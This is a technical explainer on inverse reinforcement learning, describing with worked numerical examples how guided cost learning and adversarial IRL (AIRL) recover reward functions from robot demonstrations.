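# Guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions from demonstrations

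## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why it is difficult

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score for each step of behaviour, and the computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, an expert, human or machine, performs a task several times, and the computer looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control and usually refer to cost, which is the negative of reward.

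Guided cost learning (GCL), from 2016, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from 2017, use neural networks to infer a reward from behaviour. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed both algorithms to work around difficulties that the field had known about since at least 2000. The algorithms are hard to understand without knowing those difficulties.

### A robot, a plate and a rack

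In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) had a PR2 research robot place a plate gently into one slot of a dish rack. This small task is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment: the angles of the robot's joints, the position of its gripper relative to the target, and how fast each of these is changing. An *action* is the set of torques that the motors apply at that moment. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the world moves from one state to the next, given the action, including the effects of gravity, friction and contact between the china and the rack. Nobody had an exact formula for them. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory* τ, the full sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory from the expert. Here a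 person guided the robot's arm through the motion by hand, between 25 and 30 times.

In symbols, a policy π produces a trajectory with probability

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

where s₀ is the starting state, the π terms are the robot's choices and the T terms are the dynamics. The total reward along the way is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected total. In IRL, r is the missing piece.

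### Why learn a reward at all

A good reward is hard to write by hand, even for a task as simple as putting a plate in a rack. When Finn and colleagues tried, their cost produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked one of the plates. The designer has to decide how much gentleness matters relative to getting the plate in, and it is hard to know the right balance before seeing what the robot does. Driving is harder still because, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), a programmer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, say that the helpfulness of a language model is also easier for people to demonstrate than to score.

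The other reason to infer a reward is that it can be reused when the setting changes. A copied policy only records which torques go with which states. If the rack is moved to the other side of the sink, much of that record becomes useless, but a reward for a plate resting unbroken in its slot still applies, and reinforcement learning can find new torques to earn it. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line Alexander quotes.

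That promise depends on the learned reward being right, and good behaviour is weak evidence that it is. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the slot and speed at contact, then a robot whose average totals on every feature equal the expert's also earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are. The robot can therefore do as well as the expert even if its programmers are quite wrong about the weights, so its success is little evidence that the learned reward is fit to use again.

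### Two ambiguities

Thirty demonstrations do not determine a unique policy. They cover only a narrow set of paths from the demonstrator's starting points, and any two policies that agree along those paths fit the data equally well, however they differ elsewhere. Even a complete policy, which gives the probability of every action in every state, does not determine a unique reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call IRL ill-defined for both reasons in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL.

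Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the ambiguity over rewards "degeneracy" and characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. For a finite set of states the condition fits on one line. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that choice, Pₐ the table under some other action a, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

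(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the expert can expect from that state on. The inequality therefore requires that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to states of higher value. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal. So does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it, and the sum of any two such rewards. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that leave a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best, and those that are small and mostly zero. They offered these preferences as heuristics, and a demonstration contains no evidence that the expert's real reward has either property.

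Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because some differences between rewards never change the optimal policy. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate these from differences that do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Two rewards for the plate task might differ only in whether they penalise knocking the neighbouring plates. If the demonstrator always approached from the clear side, both rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly. If the rack is then moved so that the shortest path runs through the other plates, only the reward with the penalty leads to acceptable behaviour. Gleave and Toyer note that asking a person to compare examples can settle such cases but gives that person more work.

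The best-known source of ambiguity is *reward shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s' with

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The new reward can look very different from the old one, yet the best policy stays the same. If Φ is minus the distance to the slot in centimetres and there is no discounting, moving the plate from 40 cm away to 30 cm away adds 10 to the reward, and moving it back subtracts 10. The robot therefore cannot accumulate bonuses by going in circles. With discounting, the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on along the trajectory. In a task with no fixed end and a bounded potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

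Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this and also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling by a positive factor, adding potential differences is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later extended the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies in a given task. For IRL, this means that no number of optimal demonstrations can distinguish a reward given only for a plate in the slot from one that also includes a bonus for each centimetre of progress, because both produce the same optimal behaviour. The difference can start to matter when the dynamics change, if the learned reward has absorbed the bonus as a fixed score for each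 action.

### The maximum entropy model

Real demonstrators are also imperfect. One of the thirty plate placements will be a little slow and another will wobble, and a strict assumption of optimality could leave no reward that fits all thirty except a trivial one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probabilistic assumption, on which both GCL and AIRL build. The expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward or, in terms of cost,

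p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost and Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three ways to rack the plate: a smooth one with cost 1, a slow one with cost 2 and a clumsy one with cost 3. The exponentials of the negative costs are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and Z is their sum, 0.553. The expert should then choose the smooth motion with probability 0.67, the slow one with 0.24 and the clumsy one with 0.09.

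| Trajectory | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| Slow | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| Clumsy | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely, but never impossible. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out of all the probability distributions that agree with the data, because that one requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. This deals with the first ambiguity by singling out one distribution over behaviour.

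Learning now means adjusting the costs until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. Suppose the expert gave ten demonstrations: five smooth, four slow and one clumsy. The costs above predict the smooth motion 67% of the time, but it occurred 50% of the time, so its cost should go up. The slow motion was predicted 24% of the time but occurred 40% of the time, so its cost should come down. The adjustment stops when the predicted and observed frequencies agree.

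The second ambiguity remains under this model. Adding 5 to all three costs shrinks Z by the factor that cancels the change, so the probabilities stay the same. Shaping without discounting likewise adds the same constant to the cost of every trajectory with the same start and end. Gleave and Toyer prove more generally that potential shaping doesn't change policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The scale of the costs, however, now affects the probabilities. Doubling the three costs raises the smooth motion's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, so the size of the costs can be inferred from how consistent the expert is.

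The simple formula is sound only when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or gamble on a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. Naively inserting the dynamics into the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. If the slower route is discounted steeply enough, the model then predicts that the agent gambles, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

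### The sum nobody can compute

With three trajectories, Z takes one line of arithmetic. For a robot arm with seven joints, three possible torque settings per joint, and a motion lasting 100 steps, there are 3⁷⁰⁰ possible action sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 334 zeros. Even that is a drastic simplification, because real torques vary continuously and the sum becomes an integral. A programmer still needs Z because it is the term that raises the cost of the alternatives. If training only lowered the cost of the demonstrations, a cost function that is low everywhere would do equally well.

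*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the limits of computing the sum over trajectories exactly. The first applications used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task and reuses the result for each state instead of listing whole trajectories. This is practical only when the states are few and discrete, and it requires the dynamics. For the plate, nobody knows in advance which sequences of states are physically possible, and therefore which trajectories belong in the sum.

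IRL methods without a partition function had a similar difficulty. Alexander describes the loop that Ng and Russell used when they had only sampled trajectories. It guesses a reward, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, compares that policy with the expert, adjusts the reward so that the expert scores higher than every policy found so far, and repeats. Each pass requires solving a complete control problem, which is easy on a small grid but a research project in itself on a physical arm. Finn and colleagues judged even an approximate solution inside the loop impractical for tasks of this size. GCL instead estimates Z from samples, using a policy that improves alongside the cost.

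### Copying the behaviour without the reward

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is not to infer a reward. *Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy that gives high probability to the actions the expert took in the demonstrated states. It needs no model of the dynamics, no simulator and no trial and error, and it often works for small problems. Its weakness is that errors compound. A slightly wrong torque puts the gripper a centimetre away from anywhere the demonstrator went, where the policy has less data to guide it and is more likely to err again. Finn, Christiano and colleagues describe how the policy can end up in a state far from the training data and make a catastrophic mistake.

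A different approach borrows from image generation. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two models in competition. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator is a classifier that receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between them, so that the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart and the generator gets better at fooling it. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator has a known form,

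D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the density of the real data at x and q the density of the generator's output. Where real samples are twice as common as fakes, D is 2/3. If the generator comes to match the data perfectly, p equals q and D is 1/2 everywhere: the classifier can do no better than toss a coin.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies this to behaviour, with the policy as generator and state-action pairs in place of pictures. In each round, the current policy first acts in the environment to produce trajectories. The discriminator then takes a training step to better separate the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. In GAIL's convention, the reverse of the usual one, a high D indicates the learner. Finally, the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with log D as its cost, which moves it towards behaviour that the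 discriminator classifies as the expert's. Because the policy acts in the environment during training, its training data includes the consequences of its own mistakes, unlike in behavioural cloning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. But GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

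GAIL copies behaviour well, but its log D is no use as a learned cost. As Fu and colleagues point out, the discriminator at the optimum outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so log D is about −0.69 whether the plate is in the slot or on the floor. A new policy trained on that score would have nothing to learn from. Stopping early does not help, because a half-trained discriminator measures how one particular learner differs from the expert, and the next learner will differ in other ways. Finn, Christiano and colleagues attribute the problem to the discriminator's unrestricted form. It does not use the policy's known action probabilities, so the cost remains implicit in the classifier, which GAIL discards after training. AIRL's discriminator includes those probabilities in its formula, which leaves a separate learned term that can still differ between states when the output reaches 0.5.

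## How guided cost learning works

In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues alternate between training a neural network that computes a cost for each step and training a controller that moves the robot. They use samples from the controller's trials to estimate the partition function Z, and they train the controller to reduce the cost computed by the network.

### The loss and its gradient

Write c_θ for the cost network, where θ stands for all its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under the maximum entropy model, p(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

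L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c_θ(τᵢ) + log Z.

The first term is the mean cost of the N demonstrations. The second is large when many possible trajectories are cheap. GCL estimates Z from M sampled trajectories τⱼ, which come from a distribution with density q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−c_θ(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

The gradient, which is the direction in θ that raises the loss fastest, is then

dL/dθ = (1/N) Σᵢ dc_θ(τᵢ)/dθ − Σⱼ (wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ) dc_θ(τⱼ)/dθ.

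Training moves θ in the opposite direction, so the first half lowers the cost of the expert's demonstrations and the second half raises the cost of the robot's sampled trajectories, each in proportion to its share of the total weight. When the demonstrations and the weighted samples produce equal and opposite changes in the parameters, the cost stops changing. The three-motion example worked the same way, except that its Z was computed from a complete list of motions.

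### Importance sampling

Dividing by q corrects for the policy trying some motions more often than others, since a plain average would count the frequent ones too heavily. Suppose the robot has produced two trajectories with costs 1 and 3, which its policy generates with densities 0.5 and 0.1.

| Cost | exp(−cost) | Density q | Weight w | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.60 |
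| 3 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.40 |

The estimate of Z is the average weight, about 0.62. Without dividing by the policy's probabilities, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The higher-cost trajectory gets a larger share than its cost alone would give it because the policy produces it one-fifth as often as the other, so each appearance represents more of the trajectories that the robot never tried.

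Gleave and Toyer derive the general rule, importance sampling, which estimates the average of a quantity over a distribution p that is hard to sample from by using samples from an easier distribution q. The method weights the quantity's value at each sample by p/q, then divides the weighted sum by the total weight. A constant factor in p, such as 1/Z, cancels in the division, so p need only be known up to scale.

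The probability of a trajectory also depends on the robot's dynamics, which are unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they cancel in every ratio. The model is still restricted to deterministic dynamics.

### Moving the samples to where they matter

Any q that covers every trajectory would give the right Z with unlimited samples, but with only a handful, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q. In the plate-racking example, the true Z is 0.553. Suppose an untrained policy is clumsy 98% of the time and smooth or slow 1% of the time each. Ten trials will usually all be clumsy, and the estimate will be 0.051, less than a tenth of the true value. If one of the ten is smooth, the estimate jumps to about 3.7, nearly seven times the true value. A policy that chose the motions with the model's own probabilities (0.67 for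 smooth, 0.24 for slow and 0.09 for clumsy) would get 0.553 from every sample.

The ideal sampling distribution is therefore proportional to exp(−c_θ), which is also the distribution that the model attributes to the expert. Nobody can sample from it at the start, because the cost is still unknown. The central idea of GCL is to train the policy on the current cost, so that its samples move towards the cheap trajectories that contribute most to Z. The full loop is short:

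1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller to collect new trajectories. The simulated experiments used five per round.
3. Add them to all the trajectories from earlier rounds.
4. Update the cost network on small random batches of demonstrations and samples.
5. Improve the controller slightly on the new cost, and go back to step 2.

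GCL updates the cost while training a single policy, rather than solving a complete control problem for each update. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning between cost updates can be enough, because the importance weights correct for a policy that is not yet optimal.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the moving distribution as a way to reduce variance, not as a conceptual change to the algorithm. This is mathematically correct, because the quantity being estimated doesn't depend on q. But on a physical robot with five trials per round, the variance may well determine whether the method works.

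### Improving the controller

At each of 100 time steps, the controller sets the motor torques to a linear function of the current state plus random noise, with separate coefficients for each step. To improve the controller, Finn and colleagues adapted Levine and Abbeel's 2014 method, which doesn't require a physics model.

The method first fits a linear model of the dynamics to the latest trials. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and the torques, again with a separate fit for each time step. Five trials alone are far too few for this, because the state in the plate task has 32 dimensions. But the dynamics at neighbouring time steps are similar, so the method fits a rough global model, a mixture of Gaussians, to all the data so far and uses it as a starting assumption for each local fit. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015), which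 uses the same type of controller, reports that this makes the fit feasible even with many fewer samples than dimensions. With linear dynamics and a locally quadratic cost, the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory, can then compute the best controller by working backwards from the last time step.

Left alone, that calculation can return a controller very unlike the previous one. The robot would then move through states where the linear fit no longer holds; *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) warns that such fits are valid only in a small region around the current controller. Each update must therefore satisfy

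D_KL(q_new ‖ q_old) ≤ ε,

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The limit has a second benefit in GCL, because it keeps the controller from fitting itself too closely to a cost that is still badly wrong in the early rounds. The size of ε adapts to how well the predicted improvement matches the real one. Since the cost itself changes between rounds, Finn and colleagues measure both improvements with the preceding cost.

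The controller also has to keep some variety in its behaviour. It minimises

E_q[c_θ(τ)] − H(q),

the expected cost minus the entropy H, which measures how spread out the distribution q is. In the plate example, a policy that always picks the smooth motion has cost 1 and entropy 0, for a total of 1. The policy that uses the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has a higher expected cost, 1.42, but its entropy is 0.83, so its total is only 0.59. That is the lowest total possible. Without the entropy term the controller would collapse onto the smooth motion, and the estimate of Z would miss the other two.

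### Old trials and demonstrations in the sample batch

Robot time is expensive, so GCL keeps the trajectories from every earlier controller. Each controller had its own density, and using only the density of the one that produced a given trajectory can give wild weights. Say the first controller had a density of just 0.02 for a smooth motion of cost 1 but happened to produce it anyway. Its weight would be 0.368/0.02, or about 18, enough to swamp the rest of the batch. GCL instead divides by the average density over all k controllers so far, which replaces 1/q with

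zⱼ = 1 / [(1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τⱼ)].

If a second controller has a density of 0.5 for the same motion, the average density is 0.26 and the weight drops to 1.4.

The sample batch also has to include some of the demonstrations. If it doesn't, and none of the robot's trajectories in the batch resembles a demonstration, training can raise the cost of the samples indefinitely while the cost of the demonstrations stays near zero. The estimate of log Z then falls without limit, and the loss has no minimum. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches. Including demonstrations prevents it. With a single demonstration of cost c and importance weight z in a batch of M trajectories, the estimate of Z is at least z·exp(−c)/M, so the loss can't fall below log(z/M), however high the other costs rise.

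The demonstrations also improve coverage. Early in training the policy may never produce a low-cost trajectory, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that the estimate then has very high variance. Adding demonstrations helps because training assigns them low cost. They need weights too, but nobody knows the density with which a person produces a particular arm movement, so GCL approximates it by fitting one Gaussian distribution to all the demonstrations. If GCL instead uses the current model's density, exp(−c_θ)/Z, it becomes equivalent to a kind of GAN, the starting point for AIRL.

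Finn and colleagues tested several of these components on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from four known distributions. When the importance weights used the true densities of the demonstrations, the KL divergence between GCL's trajectories and the true distribution was 230.66, summed over 100 time steps. With the Gaussian approximation it was 272.71, so the approximation did little harm. Without importance weights, GCL found roughly the right average path but far too much variation around it. Without the entropy term, it found a similar path with no variation. This is good evidence that GCL needs both importance weights and the entropy term, but the system was very simple, and the KL divergence compares trajectories, not costs.

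### The cost network and its two regularisers

Earlier methods usually defined the cost as a weighted sum of features that an engineer had designed. GCL learns the features as well:

c_θ(s_t, a_t) = ‖A·y_t + b‖² + w‖a_t‖².

Here y_t = f_θ(s_t) is a list of features that a neural network computes from the state, and training adjusts A and b along with the network. The last term penalises large torques with a fixed weight w, so the part of the cost that depends on the action is not learned. Training starts with f_θ set to the identity function, so y_t is initially the state itself and the cost is an ordinary quadratic. Finn and colleagues found that this starting point helped the learned cost generalise.

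A flexible network makes the ambiguity of IRL worse. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, the cost network had about 16,000 parameters and only 20 demonstrations to learn from. The usual remedy, a penalty on large parameters, is often too weak here, because equal changes in two parameters can have very unequal effects on the cost. GCL instead penalises the way the cost changes along a trajectory. The first penalty applies to demonstrations and samples alike:

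g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c(s_{t+1}) − c(s_t)) − (c(s_t) − c(s_{t−1}))]².

The "local constant rate" (lcr) term penalizes changes in how fast the cost rises or falls. A cost that runs 10, 8, 6, 4 over successive steps has no penalty, because it falls by 2 each time. A cost that runs 10, 9, 3, 2 falls unevenly and has a penalty of 50. The term is based on the assumption that the true cost varies slowly over time. This is doubtful when the task changes abruptly, such as when a plate hits the rack, and Finn and colleagues concede that a sharp change in cost is sometimes preferable. They found slowly changing costs adequate for every behaviour they tried.

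The second penalty applies to the demonstrations only:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c(s_t) − c(s_{t−1}) − 1)]².

The monotonicity penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily during a demonstration, although the formula as printed penalizes only rises of more than 1 per step. A rise from 4 to 4.5 adds no penalty, while a rise from 4 to 7 adds (3 − 1)² = 4. The penalty assumes that the task is to reach a goal and that the expert makes steady progress towards it. This suits placing a plate in a rack but suits walking poorly, because a walker repeats the same cycle of states and never reaches a final one.

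In tests on simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to get the peg into the hole. The second helped in three of the four. These gains come from prior knowledge about the task and do not show that the learned cost is closer to the expert's. For instance, optimal demonstrations fit both plate rewards equally well, but the second penalty favours the one with a bonus for progress, whichever the expert had. Gleave and Toyer count both penalties and the network's form among the "tricks" that GCL needs in practice, and say they particularly suit the goal-reaching tasks in the original experiments.

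### Relative entropy and path integral IRL

GCL had two close predecessors, which also estimated Z from samples and needed no model of the dynamics. They differed mainly in using a linear cost and in drawing their samples from a distribution that did not adapt to the learned cost.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that produces trajectories with distribution Q. They look for the distribution P with the smallest KL divergence from Q whose average features match those of the demonstrations within a tolerance. The solution is

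P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(τ)) / Z,

where fᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If Q is uniform, this is the maximum entropy model again. The gradient comes from importance sampling, and the unknown dynamics cancel because they appear in both the target and the sampling distribution.

This can work well. On a grid of 2,500 squares, Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and ten trajectories of random actions. In ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, the policy trained on their learned reward reached 100% success with 1,000 sampled trajectories. But they gave the algorithm 290 features for that task, including some that indicated whether the ball was in the cup. Such features already describe much of the task. GCL's network has to learn its own features,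 and random motions of a seven-jointed arm provide little useful information for doing so. In the simulated comparisons by Finn and colleagues, more samples generally did not improve the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents GCL as an extension of the relative entropy method that replaces an uninformed baseline with policy optimisation.

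Path integral IRL samples near the demonstrations instead. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) took 50 noisy variations on one demonstrated path and treated these as if they were every possible trajectory, with no importance weights. In each round they also added the trajectory that was optimal under the current cost, which made the method closer to GCL than a 2010 version that kept its samples fixed. Finn and colleagues compared GCL with a later path integral method, from *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* by Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013).

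More recent evidence also favours updating the samples as the learned cost changes. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, tested path integral IRL with 20 fixed, noisy variations on a demonstration. The learned cost failed to bring a point mass to its target in two of three obstacle courses, and left a simulated robot arm mostly still. Their own method computes a new trajectory from the current cost in each round, and succeeded on the arm with 14 samples. The first of these trajectories went straight towards the goal and through the obstacles, a kind of mistake that small variations on a good demonstration never contain.

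However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptive sampling, because the method of Mehrdad and colleagues also has a rule for accepting or rejecting each change to the cost, a regulariser and a way of reusing partial trajectories. When they removed these three components on the obstacle course, the method failed. It also relies on hand-designed features and a known model of the dynamics, neither of which GCL requires.

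### A cost and a controller

GCL returns both the trained cost network and the final controller, and the controller can be much better than the cost. The controller only has to succeed from one starting arrangement, such as one position of the rack, so the cost only needs to be right along the paths the robot takes from there. Training has corrected the cost only along those paths and the demonstrations, and the network extrapolates everywhere else. A new controller trained from scratch on the finished cost may reach a region where the extrapolated cost is low but doesn't reflect how well the robot is doing the task.

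To handle a new arrangement, one can either hold the learned cost fixed and train a new controller on it, or run all of GCL again in the new arrangement with the old demonstrations and fresh samples. Finn and colleagues found that rerunning GCL typically succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. They suspect that the fresh samples provide information about which variations in the task matter, which a few dozen demonstrations lack. They describe keeping the controller and discarding the cost as a reasonable way to use the algorithm, and in those cases GCL is a method of imitation. To get a cost that generalizes better, they proposed training on one new arrangement after another until the samples cover enough of the task, but left this to future work.

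## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and one part of that classifier is a reward function. It builds on a result by Finn, Christiano and colleagues, who showed that guided cost learning is mathematically the same as training a GAN with an unusual discriminator.

### A discriminator that contains the policy

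The best discriminator, D = p/(p + q), now compares the density p of the expert's behaviour with the density q of the generator's. In most GANs nobody can compute q, because an image generator comes with no formula for how probable a given picture is. A policy does have one: q(τ) is the product of its action probabilities along the trajectory, since the dynamics cancel as they do in GCL. Finn, Christiano and colleagues put this known q into the formula and used the maximum entropy model for p:

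D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] / [exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)].

The only unknowns left are the cost network c and the number Z. In the plate example, smooth, slow and clumsy motions had costs of 1, 2 and 3, which gave them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under the expert. If the current policy produces smooth motions 20% of the time, slow ones 30% and clumsy ones 50%, then D is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.20), or 0.77, for a smooth motion and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.50), or 0.15, for a clumsy one.

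The change requires very little code. An ordinary classifier computes a number and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The new one first subtracts log q from that number, and log Z acts as an adjustable offset. An ordinary discriminator must learn the whole ratio p/(p + q), which changes whenever the policy does. Here the correct cost is the same for every policy, because D is optimal exactly when exp(−c)/Z equals p. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could make training considerably more stable.

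### Why this is guided cost learning

The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss: the mean of −log D over the demonstrations plus the mean of −log(1 − D) over the policy's trajectories. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / (½exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½q(τ))],

where E_μ is the average over an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. This is GCL's importance-sampling estimate of the partition function with one substitution: the current model's density, exp(−c)/Z, replaces the Gaussian that GCL fits to the demonstrations.

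The derivative with respect to the cost parameters θ also matches:

dL/dθ = E_p[dc/dθ] − E_μ[w · dc/dθ], with w = (exp(−c)/Z) / (½exp(−c)/Z + ½q).

The match holds if one treats the denominators of GCL's weights as constants when differentiating.

That leaves the policy. GAN designers commonly train the generator to minimise either log(1 − D), which gives very little signal while the fakes are still obvious, or −log D. Finn, Christiano and colleagues add the two, and most of the terms cancel:

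E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) + log Z.

Since log Z stays constant while the policy trains, the policy is minimising expected cost minus entropy, exactly as GCL's controller does.

*f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a competing algorithm, points out that the substitution in the weights biases the gradient until training has converged. The plate example gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the expert's real frequencies are 50%, 40% and 10%, the costs are still 1, 2 and 3, and the policy is the one above. The classifier's Z then settles at about 0.48, while the true value is 0.553. The two values agree once the costs fit the demonstrations.

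When a policy's probabilities are known, it can be trained without a GAN by adjusting it to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, which is called behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that a policy of limited flexibility trained this way spreads its probability over everything the expert did, including the gaps in between. For example, if the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that can only produce a single bell curve of directions will centre it on the obstacle. A cost function can easily be low on both sides and high in the middle, and a policy trained to minimise that cost will settle on one side, which avoids the collision but loses some of the expert's variety.

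Fu and colleagues named this method GAN-GCL and ran what they believe were the first experiments with it. The 2016 paper was purely theoretical.

### The problem with judging whole trajectories

GAN-GCL performed badly in those experiments, which Fu and colleagues attribute to high variance from classifying entire trajectories. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason. Thirty plate demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 3,000 steps but give a trajectory classifier only 30 examples of expert behaviour. A neural network can easily memorise 30 examples, and Fu and colleagues found that the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

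Small differences also multiply along a trajectory. Suppose the expert's probability for each action it takes is 10% higher than the policy's. Over 100 steps the ratio p/q is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and an accurate discriminator outputs 0.9999. This output is close to 1 even though the policy is nearly right at every step, and it doesn't show which steps need to change. Arenz and Neumann (2020) add in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step, so they can't be used if a score exists only for the trajectory as a whole.

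### Judging one step at a time

AIRL classifies single steps. Its simplest discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)],

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The network f takes the place of the negative cost, so high values are now good. There is no Z. In GAN-GCL one number normalised the distribution over all trajectories, but here f itself has to take values that make exp(f) a probability distribution over the actions in each state.

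If training succeeds completely, the policy equals the expert's policy π_E and D is ½ everywhere. That requires exp(f) = π_E(a|s), and so

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

Unlike GAIL's log D, f still differs from one action to another when D is ½ everywhere.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, log π_E is also the *advantage* of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the value of a state, which is the reward the expert can expect from there on plus a bonus for randomness, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The equality holds because the model assumes the expert chooses actions with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions.

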